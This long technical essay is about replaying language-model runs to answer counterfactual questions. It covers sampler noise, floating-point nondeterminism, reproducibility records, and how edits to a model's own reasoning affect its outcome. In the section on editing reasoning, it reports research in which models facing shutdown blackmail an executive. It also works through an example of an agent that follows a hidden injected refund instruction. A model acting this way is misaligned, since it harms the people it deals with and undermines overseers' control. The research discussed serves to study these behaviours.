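The objection is right about claims concerning runs from before the sampler was replaced. Installing one of the two samplers from the cleaning products example doesn't show what the other would have done in an earlier run. Findings about averages still apply to earlier runs, because both samplers follow the same probabilities. Claims about individual runs after the replacement are also sound if the researcher presents them as claims about the model together with the new sampler. If the original system already used Gumbel-max, saving the generator's state improves the record without changing the sampler.

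### What shared noise is useful for

Another reply is that shared noise can do things that fresh draws can't, such as reduce the number of runs needed to compare two similar models. Beckers doesn't dispute this, and regards Gumbel-max replay as a way of favouring replies close to the original. The 2025 version of Beckers's paper calls the two methods complementary.

When a researcher compares two models, every coupling of their random noise gives the same average difference. The researcher can therefore choose the coupling that needs the fewest runs without believing anything about what would have happened, so the usefulness of shared noise is not evidence that it gives the true counterfactual.

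Noise that keeps the reply close to the original is a disadvantage for some purposes. A common way to explain an output is to look for a small change in the prompt that would have changed the output a lot, and this noise makes such changes harder to find. Beckers also suggests testing whether a model can correctly predict how it would have replied to another prompt. Fresh draws suit this test better, since the model has no access to the random numbers behind its earlier reply and could at best predict the probabilities. But they are practical only for questions with few possible answers, such as multiple choice, because nobody could run the model often enough to estimate the probability of each possible long reply.

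Fresh draws also have an odd consequence. In one of Beckers's own examples, a model picks one of 1,000 outputs with equal probability, whatever the prompt, and produces output 1. Under the simple semantics, if the prompt had been different, there is only one chance in 1,000 that the model would still have produced output 1, even though the prompt doesn't affect any of the probabilities. If the graph had no arrow from the prompt to the output, the same rule would make output 1 certain. The result therefore depends on whether the graph includes an arrow that has no effect on the probabilities.

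The 2026 version of the paper offers a way to require counterfactual stability without hidden noise. A selection function lists the outputs that may replace the original one, and the model's ordinary probabilities for the listed outputs are rescaled to add up to 1. Beckers uses an example from other researchers to argue that this avoids an arbitrary feature of Gumbel-max. Three possible outputs, A, B and C, have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 with the original prompt, and 0.4, 0 and 0.6 with the new one. If the original output was B, Gumbel-max gives A a 35% chance of replacing it, and Beckers's rule gives A 40%. Beckers says that nothing in the observation justifies the higher probability that Gumbel-max gives C.

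However, the selection rule has a defect of its own, which appears when we apply it to 100 runs with the original prompt.

| Original output | Runs | Beckers's stable rule | Gumbel-max (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 12 A, 18 C | 26 A, 4 C |
| B | 40 | 16 A, 24 C | 14 A, 26 C |
| C | 30 | 30 C | 30 C |
| All | 100 | 28 A, 72 C | 40 A, 60 C |

An experiment with the new prompt would produce A in 40% of runs. The Gumbel-max counterfactuals also total 40%, but those from the stable rule total only 28%. If the stable rule's counterfactuals described what each run would have produced, the 100 runs together would produce A less often than the model does. The simple semantics, which has no stability requirement, avoids this problem. Some other couplings that assign A to exactly 40% of the runs that produced B would avoid it too, so Beckers is right that stability doesn't require Gumbel-max.

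### "Would" and "might"

Philosophers were debating this kind of question long before language models existed. In a 1973 essay reprinted in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, David Lewis asks what would have been true if the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi had been compatriots. Roughly, Lewis counts a "would" statement as true if it holds in all the possible situations most similar to the actual one. A situation in which both men are French seems as similar to the actual one as a situation in which both are Italian. So it is false that both would have been French and false that both would have been Italian, but true that they might have been either.

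For Lewis, "if A, it might be that C" denies that "if A, it would not be that C". If we treat the sampler's possible choices as tied in the same way, it is false that the model would have refused the prompt with the poster and false that it would have answered, so it might have done either. Beckers also asks what the output "might" have been. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023), which defends a rival theory, suggests that Beckers's counterfactuals may be close to Lewis's.

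Robert Stalnaker's earlier analysis assumed a single most similar situation for each supposition. It follows that either C would have been true or C would have been false, a principle called conditional excluded middle. Lewis thought it implausible that two situations never tie for most similar. According to the summary in *Defending Conditional Excluded Middle*, Stalnaker (1980) replied in *A Defense of Conditional Excluded Middle* that both statements about the composers are indeterminate, but that it is true that one or the other holds. Lewis had already described a compromise of this kind, which breaks the tie arbitrarily and counts a statement as true only if it is true however the tie is broken.

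Replay with recorded noise satisfies Stalnaker's principle, because the program gives exactly one reply to each prompt. When the sampler is unknown, the bounds on a counterfactual work much like the compromise. In the example of the two wordings, "the chance of refusal is at least 0.43" is true under every coupling, while "the chance is 0.60" is true under only some.

Philosophers still dispute whether there is a fact about how a coin would have landed if someone had flipped it. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz report in *Illusions of Commutativity* that the view that there is one has become more popular because of linguistic evidence. If you deny that the coin would have landed heads, you seem to be claiming that it would not have landed heads, so the two claims could not both be false. Lewis noticed this too, and found it awkward for his own theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals*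 (2019) calls his link between "would" and "might" controversial.

Evidence about English can help us decide how to report a result when nobody recorded the noise, though it can't show which number a sampler drew. On any of these theories, you can say "It might have refused, with a chance of 40%." Leitgeb allows "would" when the chance is very high, so on his theory you could say that a model would have refused a prompt it refuses in 99.99% of runs.

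### Dawid's objection

In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) raised a different worry, that nobody can check the assumptions statisticians make about unobserved outcomes, even when their conclusions depend on those assumptions. He argued that counterfactuals are unnecessary for working out the likely effects of a treatment, and can mislead. Lin connects this argument to conditional excluded middle. If the world is not deterministic, the treatment might or might not have cured an untreated patient, and assuming that one of these results was already settled is a kind of fatalism.

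In his published response, *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* (2000), Pearl conceded that fixed responses look fatalistic if u only identifies a person. They look less so if u also includes everything else that affects the outcome. An operator can record such a u for a model's run, but a doctor can't record one for a patient.

A later theorem supports Dawid's point about evidence. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves that statistical data can't verify any assumption strong enough to let researchers infer counterfactual probabilities from experiments in general. This limit applies to a language model only while its sampler is hidden, because the sampler's code is a different kind of evidence from statistical data.

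Dawid has continued to oppose the use of counterfactuals in medicine. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call a proposal by Pearl and others for choosing individual patients' treatments "dangerously misguided" and defend ordinary decision theory instead. But Dawid distinguishes predicting the effects of a cause from finding the cause of an effect that has already happened. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he admits, "I haven't been able to escape counterfactuals, which annoys me."

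### When the answer matters

A company deciding whether to add a safety warning to its chatbot's instructions needs a prediction about future runs. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 80% of its replies to a certain question, and the warning would reduce this to 40%. Beckers, Pearl and Dawid could all recommend the warning based on an experiment with fresh noise, without knowing how the chatbot would have replied in any past run with the warning.

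The dispute matters to an investigator who wants to know whether the warning would have prevented one particular reply that injured someone. On Beckers's account, there is a 40% chance that the advice would still have been dangerous with the warning, and the fact that it was dangerous without the warning doesn't affect that chance. If the operator saved the noise and the sampler's code, the investigator can rerun the model with the warning and the same noise to get a definite answer. If neither survives, and we assume that some fixed but unknown noise was used to sample the reply, the chance is anywhere from 25% to 50%, depending on the coupling.

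## What must be stored to reproduce a run exactly?

Saving the random numbers and the sampler's code is enough only if the network computes the same probabilities in the replay as in the original run. On real hardware it often doesn't, which is why the text can vary even at temperature zero.

### Why the same prompt gives different texts at temperature zero

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so they often have to round the result of an addition, and the order of the steps can therefore change the answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates this with a format that keeps three digits. Adding 1230 and 23.4 gives 1253.4, which this format stores as 1250, so subtracting 1230 leaves 20. If we subtract 1230 from 1230 first and then add 23.4, we get 23.4 without any rounding. The lab also took eight numbers that should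 sum to zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

A language model does billions of additions for every token, and a graphics processor splits them among many small units called cores. For most operations, the order of the additions depends only on the size of the job. Cores finish in an unpredictable order, which people often blame for differences in the text a model produces, but this usually doesn't affect the result. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the result was identical every time.

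The size of the job varies because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, which is much faster than handling them one by one. In a large batch, each core has enough sums to work on whole ones. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum across cores and adds up the partial totals. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. No text passes between users' requests, but a reply can still depend on how busy the server was, so the other requests in the batch are hidden inputs to the run, just as the random numbers are.

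The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Both descriptions are correct, but even a trivial difference can change the rest of a reply. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time and then again on a busy server. Typically, the two replies to a request matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference and almost nowhere after it. They compared the replies position by position, which exaggerates the change in meaning when one reply has an extra word.

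Sometimes the difference does affect the substance of a reply. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, looked at 188 requests that required a function call, which is a command to another program. In two of them, the command changed when the other requests in the batch did, which would make an agent take a different action.

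Processing a request alone in its batch doesn't always make the output reproducible. Qi and colleagues repeatedly gave Qwen3-8B the same prompt this way and still got different texts on one type of processor. The texts became identical once they switched off one routine for computing attention, the step in which the model combines information from different tokens. In one case, a logit at the 280th token had dropped from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough to put another token's logit above it.

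### How much precision helps

A rounding error can change a logit by 0.125 because most models run in BF16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can store only multiples of 0.125, so a logit in that range can't change by less.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared BF16 with FP32, which uses twice as many bits and keeps about seven digits. The study ran several models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups that differed in processor type, number of processors and batch size. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model produced different texts across the set-ups for more than 90% of the problems in a maths benchmark when run in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

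The texts tended to diverge where two tokens were almost equally likely. In one example, one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Models that write long chains of reasoning have more chances to diverge in this way. On 30 competition problems, the reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups in BF16 and zero in FP32.

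FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the problems produced different texts. Higher precision makes mismatches rare, but an exact replay also needs the same order of addition.

### Rounding when the sampler uses noise

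In the cleaning products example, the logit of "Sorry" is 1.39 higher than that of "Never". At temperature zero, a rounding error of 0.125 can't change the reply. At temperature 1, the same error could lower the probability of "Sorry" from 0.80 to 0.78. If the sampler's recorded number was u = 0.79, the model would refuse in the original run and answer in the replay, even though the prompt and the noise were the same. Someone who had also changed the prompt's wording might attribute the difference to that change.

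Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these shifts by repeating prompts 50 times alongside varying other requests, on four models and four types of processor. Rounding moved the logits by similar amounts everywhere, but it moved the probabilities noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. The formula that turns logits into probabilities explains why. In a choice between two tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their logits changes the first token's probability p by about

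p(1 − p)δ.

With δ = 0.125, a probability of 0.5 moves by about 3 percentage points and a probability of 0.99 by about 0.1 percentage points. The effect was similar in models of the same family ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

A longer reply is more likely to change between runs. If rounding gave each token a one in 1,000 chance of changing, a 1,000-token reply would have only a 37% chance of coming out the same.

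Averages are much less sensitive. Yuan and colleagues also ran four models at temperature 0.7, four times on each problem in the maths benchmark. Across six set-ups, each model's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in BF16 and 0.03 to 0.33 in FP32. This variation is small enough to ignore in most estimates of a refusal rate, but a claim about one particular run can depend on a single token.

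### Servers that give the same reply every time

Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the graphics processor, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Kernels with this property are called batch-invariant. With them, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The new kernels were slower. Generating 1,000 short replies with a smaller model took 26 seconds on the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds after some improvements.

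Others soon built the idea into software for running models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that deterministic mode slows SGLang, one of the most popular of these programs, by 34% on average. The usual PyTorch function for picking a random token gives results that depend on the batch, so this mode gives each request its own seed and uses it to generate the noise for a Gumbel-max sampler. Researchers can therefore replay runs from a server in this mode without installing a new sampler.

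This mode makes every request in the batch use the slower kernels. Gond and colleagues found that a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second when none needed a reproducible reply, but only 415 when one did. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens with the fast kernels and then checks them in groups.

1. Write a few dozen tokens in the ordinary way.
2. Process these tokens again in a batch of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
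3. Keep the tokens up to the first mismatch, replace the mismatched token with the checked one, and continue from there.

The user sees only checked tokens. In the same test, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. In a larger test, more than half of the requests never needed a correction. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches with dummy entries so that they always have the same shape.

By November 2026, the slowdown from making runs reproducible had shrunk further. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the software switches between kernels depending on the batch. Their system fixes the few values that determine this choice. Each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as on an ordinary server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, a similar program. Sampled runs of models with up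 to 70 billion parameters replayed exactly, even with different requests in the batch. Exact replay is guaranteed only if the hardware, the software version and the fixed values stay the same, so anyone who wants to replay a run later must save those values as well.

A mode labelled "deterministic" may not be deterministic on every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define a deterministic system as one in which two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state get bit-identical logits at every position, whatever else the server is doing. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang with two attention routines each. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations passed every test. On Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some tests in every category.

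One of those categories matters especially for replay, because a model writes its reply one token at a time, while a researcher restarting a run halfway usually feeds in all the text so far at once. The two methods process jobs of different sizes, so they round differently. In vLLM's ordinary mode on Llama, they gave identical logits at only 53 of 384 positions. In its deterministic mode, they matched at all 384 on Llama, but at 5 or 192 on Gemma, depending on the attention routine. Most such mismatches wouldn't change the chosen token, but a long replay has many positions where one could. Regenerating the reply from its first token, with the original noise, avoids this particular difference. Qin and colleagues also built a server that passed all 5,488 of their comparisons and used computer-checked proofs to show why it should. It was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

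Deterministic serving also removes a problem with edited replays. If a new prompt had led to a longer reply on an ordinary server, the reply's last steps would have been batched with requests that were never batched with the original run. No record of the original run shows how the server would have grouped them. This grouping doesn't matter if the reply doesn't depend on the batch.

### What the companies that host models make available

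All of these methods require control of the server, and most of the strongest models run only on servers owned by their developers or partners. In November 2023, OpenAI let customers choose a seed. Its guide *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), since archived, said this would give "(mostly) consistent outputs". Each reply came with a system fingerprint, a code that changed when OpenAI changed its set-up. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, warns that replies can vary even when both the seed and the fingerprint match.

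Customers now have less control over sampling than they did in 2023. OpenAI's newer developer interface has no seed setting, according to a user's request titled *Support for seed Parameter in the Responses API*. The older interface still accepted one in 2025, according to another thread, *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*. Anthropic removed temperature, top-k and top-p with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, so customers using that model can't request temperature zero.

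Reasoning is a larger gap in the stored record. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before the visible reply, and those tokens are part of the context for everything that follows. OpenAI returns them encrypted, so customers can send them back in a later request but can't read them. According to the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning is hidden by default, but customers can ask for a summary. A summary can help a reader follow the reasoning, but a replay requires the exact tokens.

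OpenAI can also return the log-probabilities of the tokens in a visible reply. These can show that another word was about as likely as the one chosen, but they don't include the noise that determined the choice.

Anthropic's *Release notes* describe two features that make a complete record harder to keep. Since November 2026, customers have been able to store a conversation on Anthropic's server and send only the new messages. The server deletes the conversation within an hour of its last use, so a customer who doesn't keep a copy loses the context. The notes also describe a watermark in the text, which may be missing from an older model's replies if the customer changes the temperature, top-k or top-p. This suggests that the watermark works through the sampler. If it does, an exact replay would also need the watermark's key, which a company has good reason to keep secret.

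Even careful researchers can have gaps in their records. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) records calls to six companies' services on 1 September 2026. The researchers left temperature, top-p and seed at their defaults, and had to log those defaults as unknown because the services don't disclose them. Each reply included a model name, but it only repeated the one in the request. One of these names, "mistral-large-latest", can refer to different models over time.

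Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried to replay calls to a hosted model at temperature 1, sending identical requests with the same seed. None of the four comparable calls reproduced the original reply, while a server they controlled reproduced 34 out of 34. Four calls are a very small sample, and the host may have ignored the seed.

Researchers who depend on hosted models can still take precautions. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) ran the methods it compared on the same day, used fixed model versions where the provider offered them, repeated each test with three seeds and added a replication on an open-weight model. These steps make averages more trustworthy, but they can't recover what one past run would have produced.

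### Replaying an agent that uses tools

When a model works as an agent, much of what determines its behaviour lies outside the model. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists several ways two runs can diverge. The sampler may pick a different token, or the server may round differently. The software may put different documents or memories into the context, or handle a timeout differently when it turns the model's text into an action. A database or website may respond differently to the same action. Restoring the sampler's seed addresses only the first of these differences.

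Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish three properties that people tend to lump together as "reproducible":

- **The saved state is restored.** The files, databases and running programs are as they were at the chosen moment.
- **The continuation is identical.** With the same random numbers and no edits, the restored run matches the original step by step.
- **The continuation is the same in distribution.** With fresh random numbers, restored runs produce each outcome as often as continuations of the original would.

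A unit-level counterfactual requires a restored run to continue exactly as the original did. If the restored run differs even without an edit, researchers can't attribute a difference after an edit to the edit. An average over resampled runs requires only that the restored runs have the same distribution of continuations as the original. For example, if an agent deletes a file in 30% of its continuations from some point, restored runs should also do so about 30% of the time, but no particular run has to match. To check this, researchers need many continuations from both the original and the restored state, and should decide in advance how large a difference they will accept.

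Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that the first property can easily hold while the second fails. In their simulated tasks, tools sometimes failed at random, and a fixed script chose the actions instead of a language model. They saved a snapshot of the task in each of 24 states. They confirmed that every restored copy was identical by using hashes, which are short codes calculated from each snapshot's contents.

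They then restored each snapshot five times, in new processes started with the original run's seed. The five copies matched one another in all 24 states. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The snapshot didn't include the position in the series of random numbers, so every copy started again from the first number and its tools failed at different moments than in the original run. Restoring the seed alone helped very little. At the two failure rates, 38% and 83% of the states differed from the original, compared with about 45% and 84% expected from unrelated random numbers. When the researchers also saved and restored the position, all 24 states matched at both rates. Rerunning all the recorded steps from the beginning with the original seed also worked, because this uses up the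 same random numbers.

A researcher who compared the copies only with each other would have concluded that the replay was exact. Comparing final results would also have missed the problem, because the script retried failed tools until they worked and the final grade never differed. The missing position would probably have mattered little for a question about averages, since the tools still failed at the right rate. But for such a question, five copies that share a seed count as only one sample, because they are bound to agree. How much such errors affect agents run by real models is unknown.

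Besides random numbers, a snapshot can miss data that a program holds in memory. In another simulated environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, but the program silently kept using the version in memory. They noticed only because they compared the restored state with the saved one.

### A checklist

The table lists what an operator should save for each run and what an outside investigator of a hosted model usually has. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can save the whole model.

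| Item | What to save | What an outsider usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the number format | A name, sometimes with a version |
| Context | Every token, including hidden instructions, retrieved documents, tool descriptions and reasoning | Their own messages and the visible reply, perhaps with a summary of the reasoning |
| Sampler | The code, temperature, top-k, top-p and any watermark key | Any settings they were allowed to choose |
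| Noise | The seed and the position in the random series, or the generator's state at each token | At most a seed, which may not work |
| Arithmetic | The type and number of processors, software versions and choice of kernels, plus the batch at each step unless the server is batch-invariant | Nothing |
| Surroundings of an agent | Files, databases, memory, the clock, the tools' own random numbers and every outside response | Whatever was on their own machine |
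| Test replay | A comparison between the original run and an unedited replay | A failed match, with no way to find the cause |

An operator has to save most of this during the run, because nobody can later work out details such as which other requests were in the batch. Recorded outside responses, such as web pages, are enough to replay the original run, but they may be useless after an edit to the run, because the agent may request a page that wasn't recorded.

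## Does changing a step in the model's own text isolate that step's effect?

Researchers who want to know why a model did something usually have its text but not the random noise used to sample it. They can change one sentence of its chain of reasoning, let the model continue many times with fresh noise, and see how often the outcome differs. This measures the average effect of the new text, which may differ from the effect of the idea they meant to add or remove.

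### Inserted and resampled sentences

Suppose a model's reasoning about the cleaning products contains the sentence "This could help someone make toxic gas", and we want to know what the model would do if it expressed doubt instead. We could replace the sentence with "Maybe I'm being too cautious" and let the model continue. Or we could stop the reasoning just before the sentence, have the model write the next sentence many times, and keep the versions that express doubt.

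Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared these two methods in *Thought Branches*. In their main scenario, a model that handles a fictional company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose the affair. A second scenario gave models an opportunity to blow the whistle.

The researchers studied four open-weight reasoning models at temperature 0.7. For each model, they collected 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 times from every sentence to find out which sentences mattered most. They then inserted sentences that might discourage the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concerns, at the five most influential positions in each chain. They wrote some of these sentences and took others from other models' reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in another run.

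Inserted sentences from all three sources had almost no effect on the final outcome. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing. Results were similar at randomly chosen positions.

Macar and colleagues attribute this to how unlikely the inserted sentences are. A sentence that the model probably wouldn't have written at that point creates a context unlike the ones it normally produces, and the model tends to correct the sentence as if it were a mistake. They report that inserted sentences often seem out of place, and that the model ignores or quickly overrides them.

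The model's immediate reactions to the two kinds of sentence were more alike than the outcomes were. In the blackmail scenario, it changed its plan right after 65% of the handwritten sentences and 67% of the resampled ones. It showed no reaction to 25% of the handwritten sentences and 11% of the resampled ones. If most handwritten sentences changed the plan at first but few changed the outcome, the model probably returned to its original plan later in its reasoning.

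### What else differs between the sentences?

The resampled sentences may also have had larger effects because they contained more. A model asked for the next sentence might write, "Threatening him would be illegal, so I'll write to the chief executive instead." This expresses doubt, but it also mentions the law and commits the model to a different plan. Macar and colleagues used a numerical measure of similarity to keep the resampled sentences that were close to the meaning they wanted, but this doesn't remove whatever else those sentences contain. The invented company log mixed rudeness and risk in the same way.

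The choice can't introduce a hidden difference in the model, however, because everything the model writes next depends only on the text so far and on fresh noise. If a researcher typed in a resampled sentence token for token, the model would continue with the same probabilities as if it had written the sentence itself. So both explanations are about the words. The inserted words had little effect either because they were improbable in that context or because they were less specific.

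Sentences from the same model's other runs show that writing in the model's own style isn't enough. But those sentences came from a different point in a different chain of reasoning, so they could be both improbable and about the wrong details. To tell which problem matters, a researcher could reword each resampled sentence to make it improbable while keeping its meaning. If the effect disappeared, improbability would be responsible.

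Until then, the near-zero effects don't show that doubt is irrelevant to blackmail, and the large effects don't show that doubt alone prevents it.

Removing an idea is also difficult, because the model may express it again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared. Statements about self-preservation, such as "my survival comes first", disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. Some of this effect follows almost by definition, since a chain of reasoning that never mentions a plan to threaten the executive will rarely end in a threat.

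### How models react to an edit

A larger experiment confirms that reasoning models often recover from changes to their own reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) used maths, science and logic problems that nine models had all solved in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They changed each model's reasoning at five points in seven ways, including adding false facts, random characters and passages from Wikipedia, and drew eight continuations after each change. The models usually still reached the right answer, especially the larger models. Recovery was less common when the change came early.

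Recovery often began with an expression of doubt such as "wait". Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions sometimes made the reasoning more than three times as long. A researcher who looked only at the final answers would conclude that these insertions did almost nothing, even though they had changed most of what followed.

Edits that preserve the meaning of the reasoning can have effects too. When another model paraphrased the reasoning, accuracy fell and the models expressed less doubt afterwards. An experimenter who removed one idea and paraphrased the rest could therefore mistake the effect of the new style for the effect of the missing idea.

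The model may also react differently to the same words depending on where they appear. A chatbot's context labels each passage as coming from the user, the model, a tool or some other source. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning, such as that 5 × 16 = 96, and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they left the claim where it was and added an identical copy in a user's message, a calculator's response or a block of stored memory. They counted how often the model explicitly said the claim was wrong.

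The study covered 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 problems in each. In ten of these, adding the copy from at least one outside source significantly increased explicit correction, and the largest increase in each ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. For example, Llama 3.3 70B never flagged the planted errors in one set of logic puzzles when they appeared only in its own reasoning, but flagged 93% of them when a user's message repeated them.

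Repeating a claim might help just by drawing attention to it. In a check on one model, repeating the claim inside the reasoning raised explicit correction by only 7 points, which could easily be chance. Putting the copy in the memory block added another 47 points. So the label itself had an effect, at least in that test.

But explicit correction is a narrow measure, because models often reached the right answer without mentioning the planted error. The labels made no significant difference to the accuracy of final answers. The researchers also kept only problems on which a model had failed to correct the error unprompted. Models trained to reason at length flagged more errors to begin with, and DeepSeek-R1 flagged all of them under every label.

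Two other studies found that labels had little effect on correction itself. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), showing a model its own correct solution reduced the effect of bad advice by 22.3 points, compared with 22.2 when the same solution was presented as another participant's work. In one comparison in *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models corrected every wrong answer, whether it was labeled as their own or as another model's. The results together suggest that labels affect whether a model points out an error more reliably than they affect whether it makes one. A researcher who inserts a sentence should still keep its label the same in every condition.

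### Changing earlier replies in a conversation

In a long conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of the context for later ones. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how much individual replies matter in conversations where a simulated user revealed a task bit by bit. They replaced one of the model's replies with the word "Acknowledged", resent the recorded user messages and had the model generate all its later replies again.

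They applied this to 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it got the whole task at once. In 63.7% of them, replacing at least one reply improved the final result. In the average conversation, 32% of the replacements improved the result, 58% made no difference and 11% made it worse.

The 63.7% is a weak basis for blaming particular replies. Each conversation had about six replies to replace, so there were several chances for a rerun to do better by luck. The researchers had also chosen conversations that went badly, so many results had more room to improve than to get worse.

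They dealt with part of this problem by also rerunning 40 conversations from the same points without edits. Editing helped more than rerunning, by an average of 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.154). This control used a single model, Qwen3-14B, but it is good evidence that the model's earlier replies sometimes harmed its later ones.

Each effect is that of replacing a reply with "Acknowledged", which removes anything useful in the reply as well as any mistake. This may be why replacing all the earlier replies improved results on function calls but worsened them on programming tasks. The experiment also kept the user's messages fixed, although a real user who asked a question and got "Acknowledged" would probably have written something different next.

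All of these runs were at temperature zero, where one edited rerun should in theory be enough to show what would have happened. To check, Li and colleagues took the replacement with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more. All three runs agreed in only 43 of the 60 conversations on whether the replacement helped, harmed or made no difference.

### Redrawing one step redraws all the later ones

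Resampling avoids handwritten text, but it makes it harder to tell which step caused a result. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool for finding the step where an agent's run went wrong. Asking another model to read the record and name the step is only about 14% accurate on one benchmark. The tool instead goes back to a step, lets the agent choose again, and runs it forward many times to see how often the bad outcome recurs.

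Imagine a customer service agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. It then takes three steps:

1. It looks up the order with one of two search tools, which give the same information.
2. It decides whether to follow the instruction, which it does 40% of the time.
3. It carries out its decision.

In the recorded run, the agent issued the refund. Here is what happens if we redraw from each step and keep everything before it the same.

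| Redraw from | Runs that end in a refund | Difference from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (search) | 40% | 60 points |
| Step 2 (decision) | 40% | 60 points |
| Step 3 (execution) | 100% | 0 points |

The choice of search tool has no effect on the refund, but it appears to matter as much as the decision because going back to step 1 also makes the agent redo step 2.

Shah's solution is to pick the last step at which choosing again still makes a detectable difference. In this example, that is step 2, because the agent has committed to the refund by step 3. Shah tested the rule on a simulated three-step process whose middle step was decisive, and the rule correctly identified that step.

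The step the rule picks can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent would back out at step 3 in 2% of runs. Twenty reruns would probably not reveal this, so the rule would pick step 2. Several thousand reruns would reveal it, and the rule would pick step 3, although the agent hadn't changed.

Another way to remove the problem is to compare each row of the table with the next. Keeping the recorded choice of search tool leaves the refund rate at 40%, the same as when it is redrawn, so that choice contributed nothing. Keeping the recorded decision raises the rate from 40% to 100%, so the decision contributed 60 points. Macar and colleagues used this kind of comparison in an experiment on screening job applicants. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, but writing it barely changed the chance of rejection, because the earlier reasoning had almost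 always determined the outcome already.

Neither method is satisfactory when two steps cause a failure together. In another of Shah's simulations, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and the reported total implies that each redrawn step goes wrong 30% of the time. Redrawing from the first step lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 100% to 9% (0.3 × 0.3), and redrawing from the second lowers it to 30%. These effects of 91 and 70 points add up to 161, although redrawing both steps lowers the chance by only 91 points. The rule of the last step would attribute the failure to the second step alone.

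For such cases, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. It measures how much keeping a step's recorded choice raises the chance of failure, first with the other step redrawn and then with the other step kept, and averages the two:

½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1.00 − 0.30)] = 0.455.

Each step gets half of the 0.91, and the tool's estimates were close, at 0.44 and 0.45. But with a real agent, this calculation requires keeping a later action after redrawing an earlier one. The agent might never have taken that action in the new situation, so the calculation has the same problem as inserting text.

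### Why this is not a counterfactual about the recorded run

Shah's method draws fresh noise from the chosen step onwards, so it estimates how often the agent would issue a refund from that point. The estimate answers an interventional question, not a counterfactual one about the recorded run.

The two can differ a lot, even in the refund example. Suppose the operator had saved the noise and replayed the run with the other search tool. The tools give the same information, so if the probabilities at step 2 are unchanged, the original noise leads to the same decision and the agent issues the refund again. The counterfactual effect of changing the search tool is then zero for this run. The 60% of fresh reruns without a refund differ from the recorded run only because the noise at step 2 was different.

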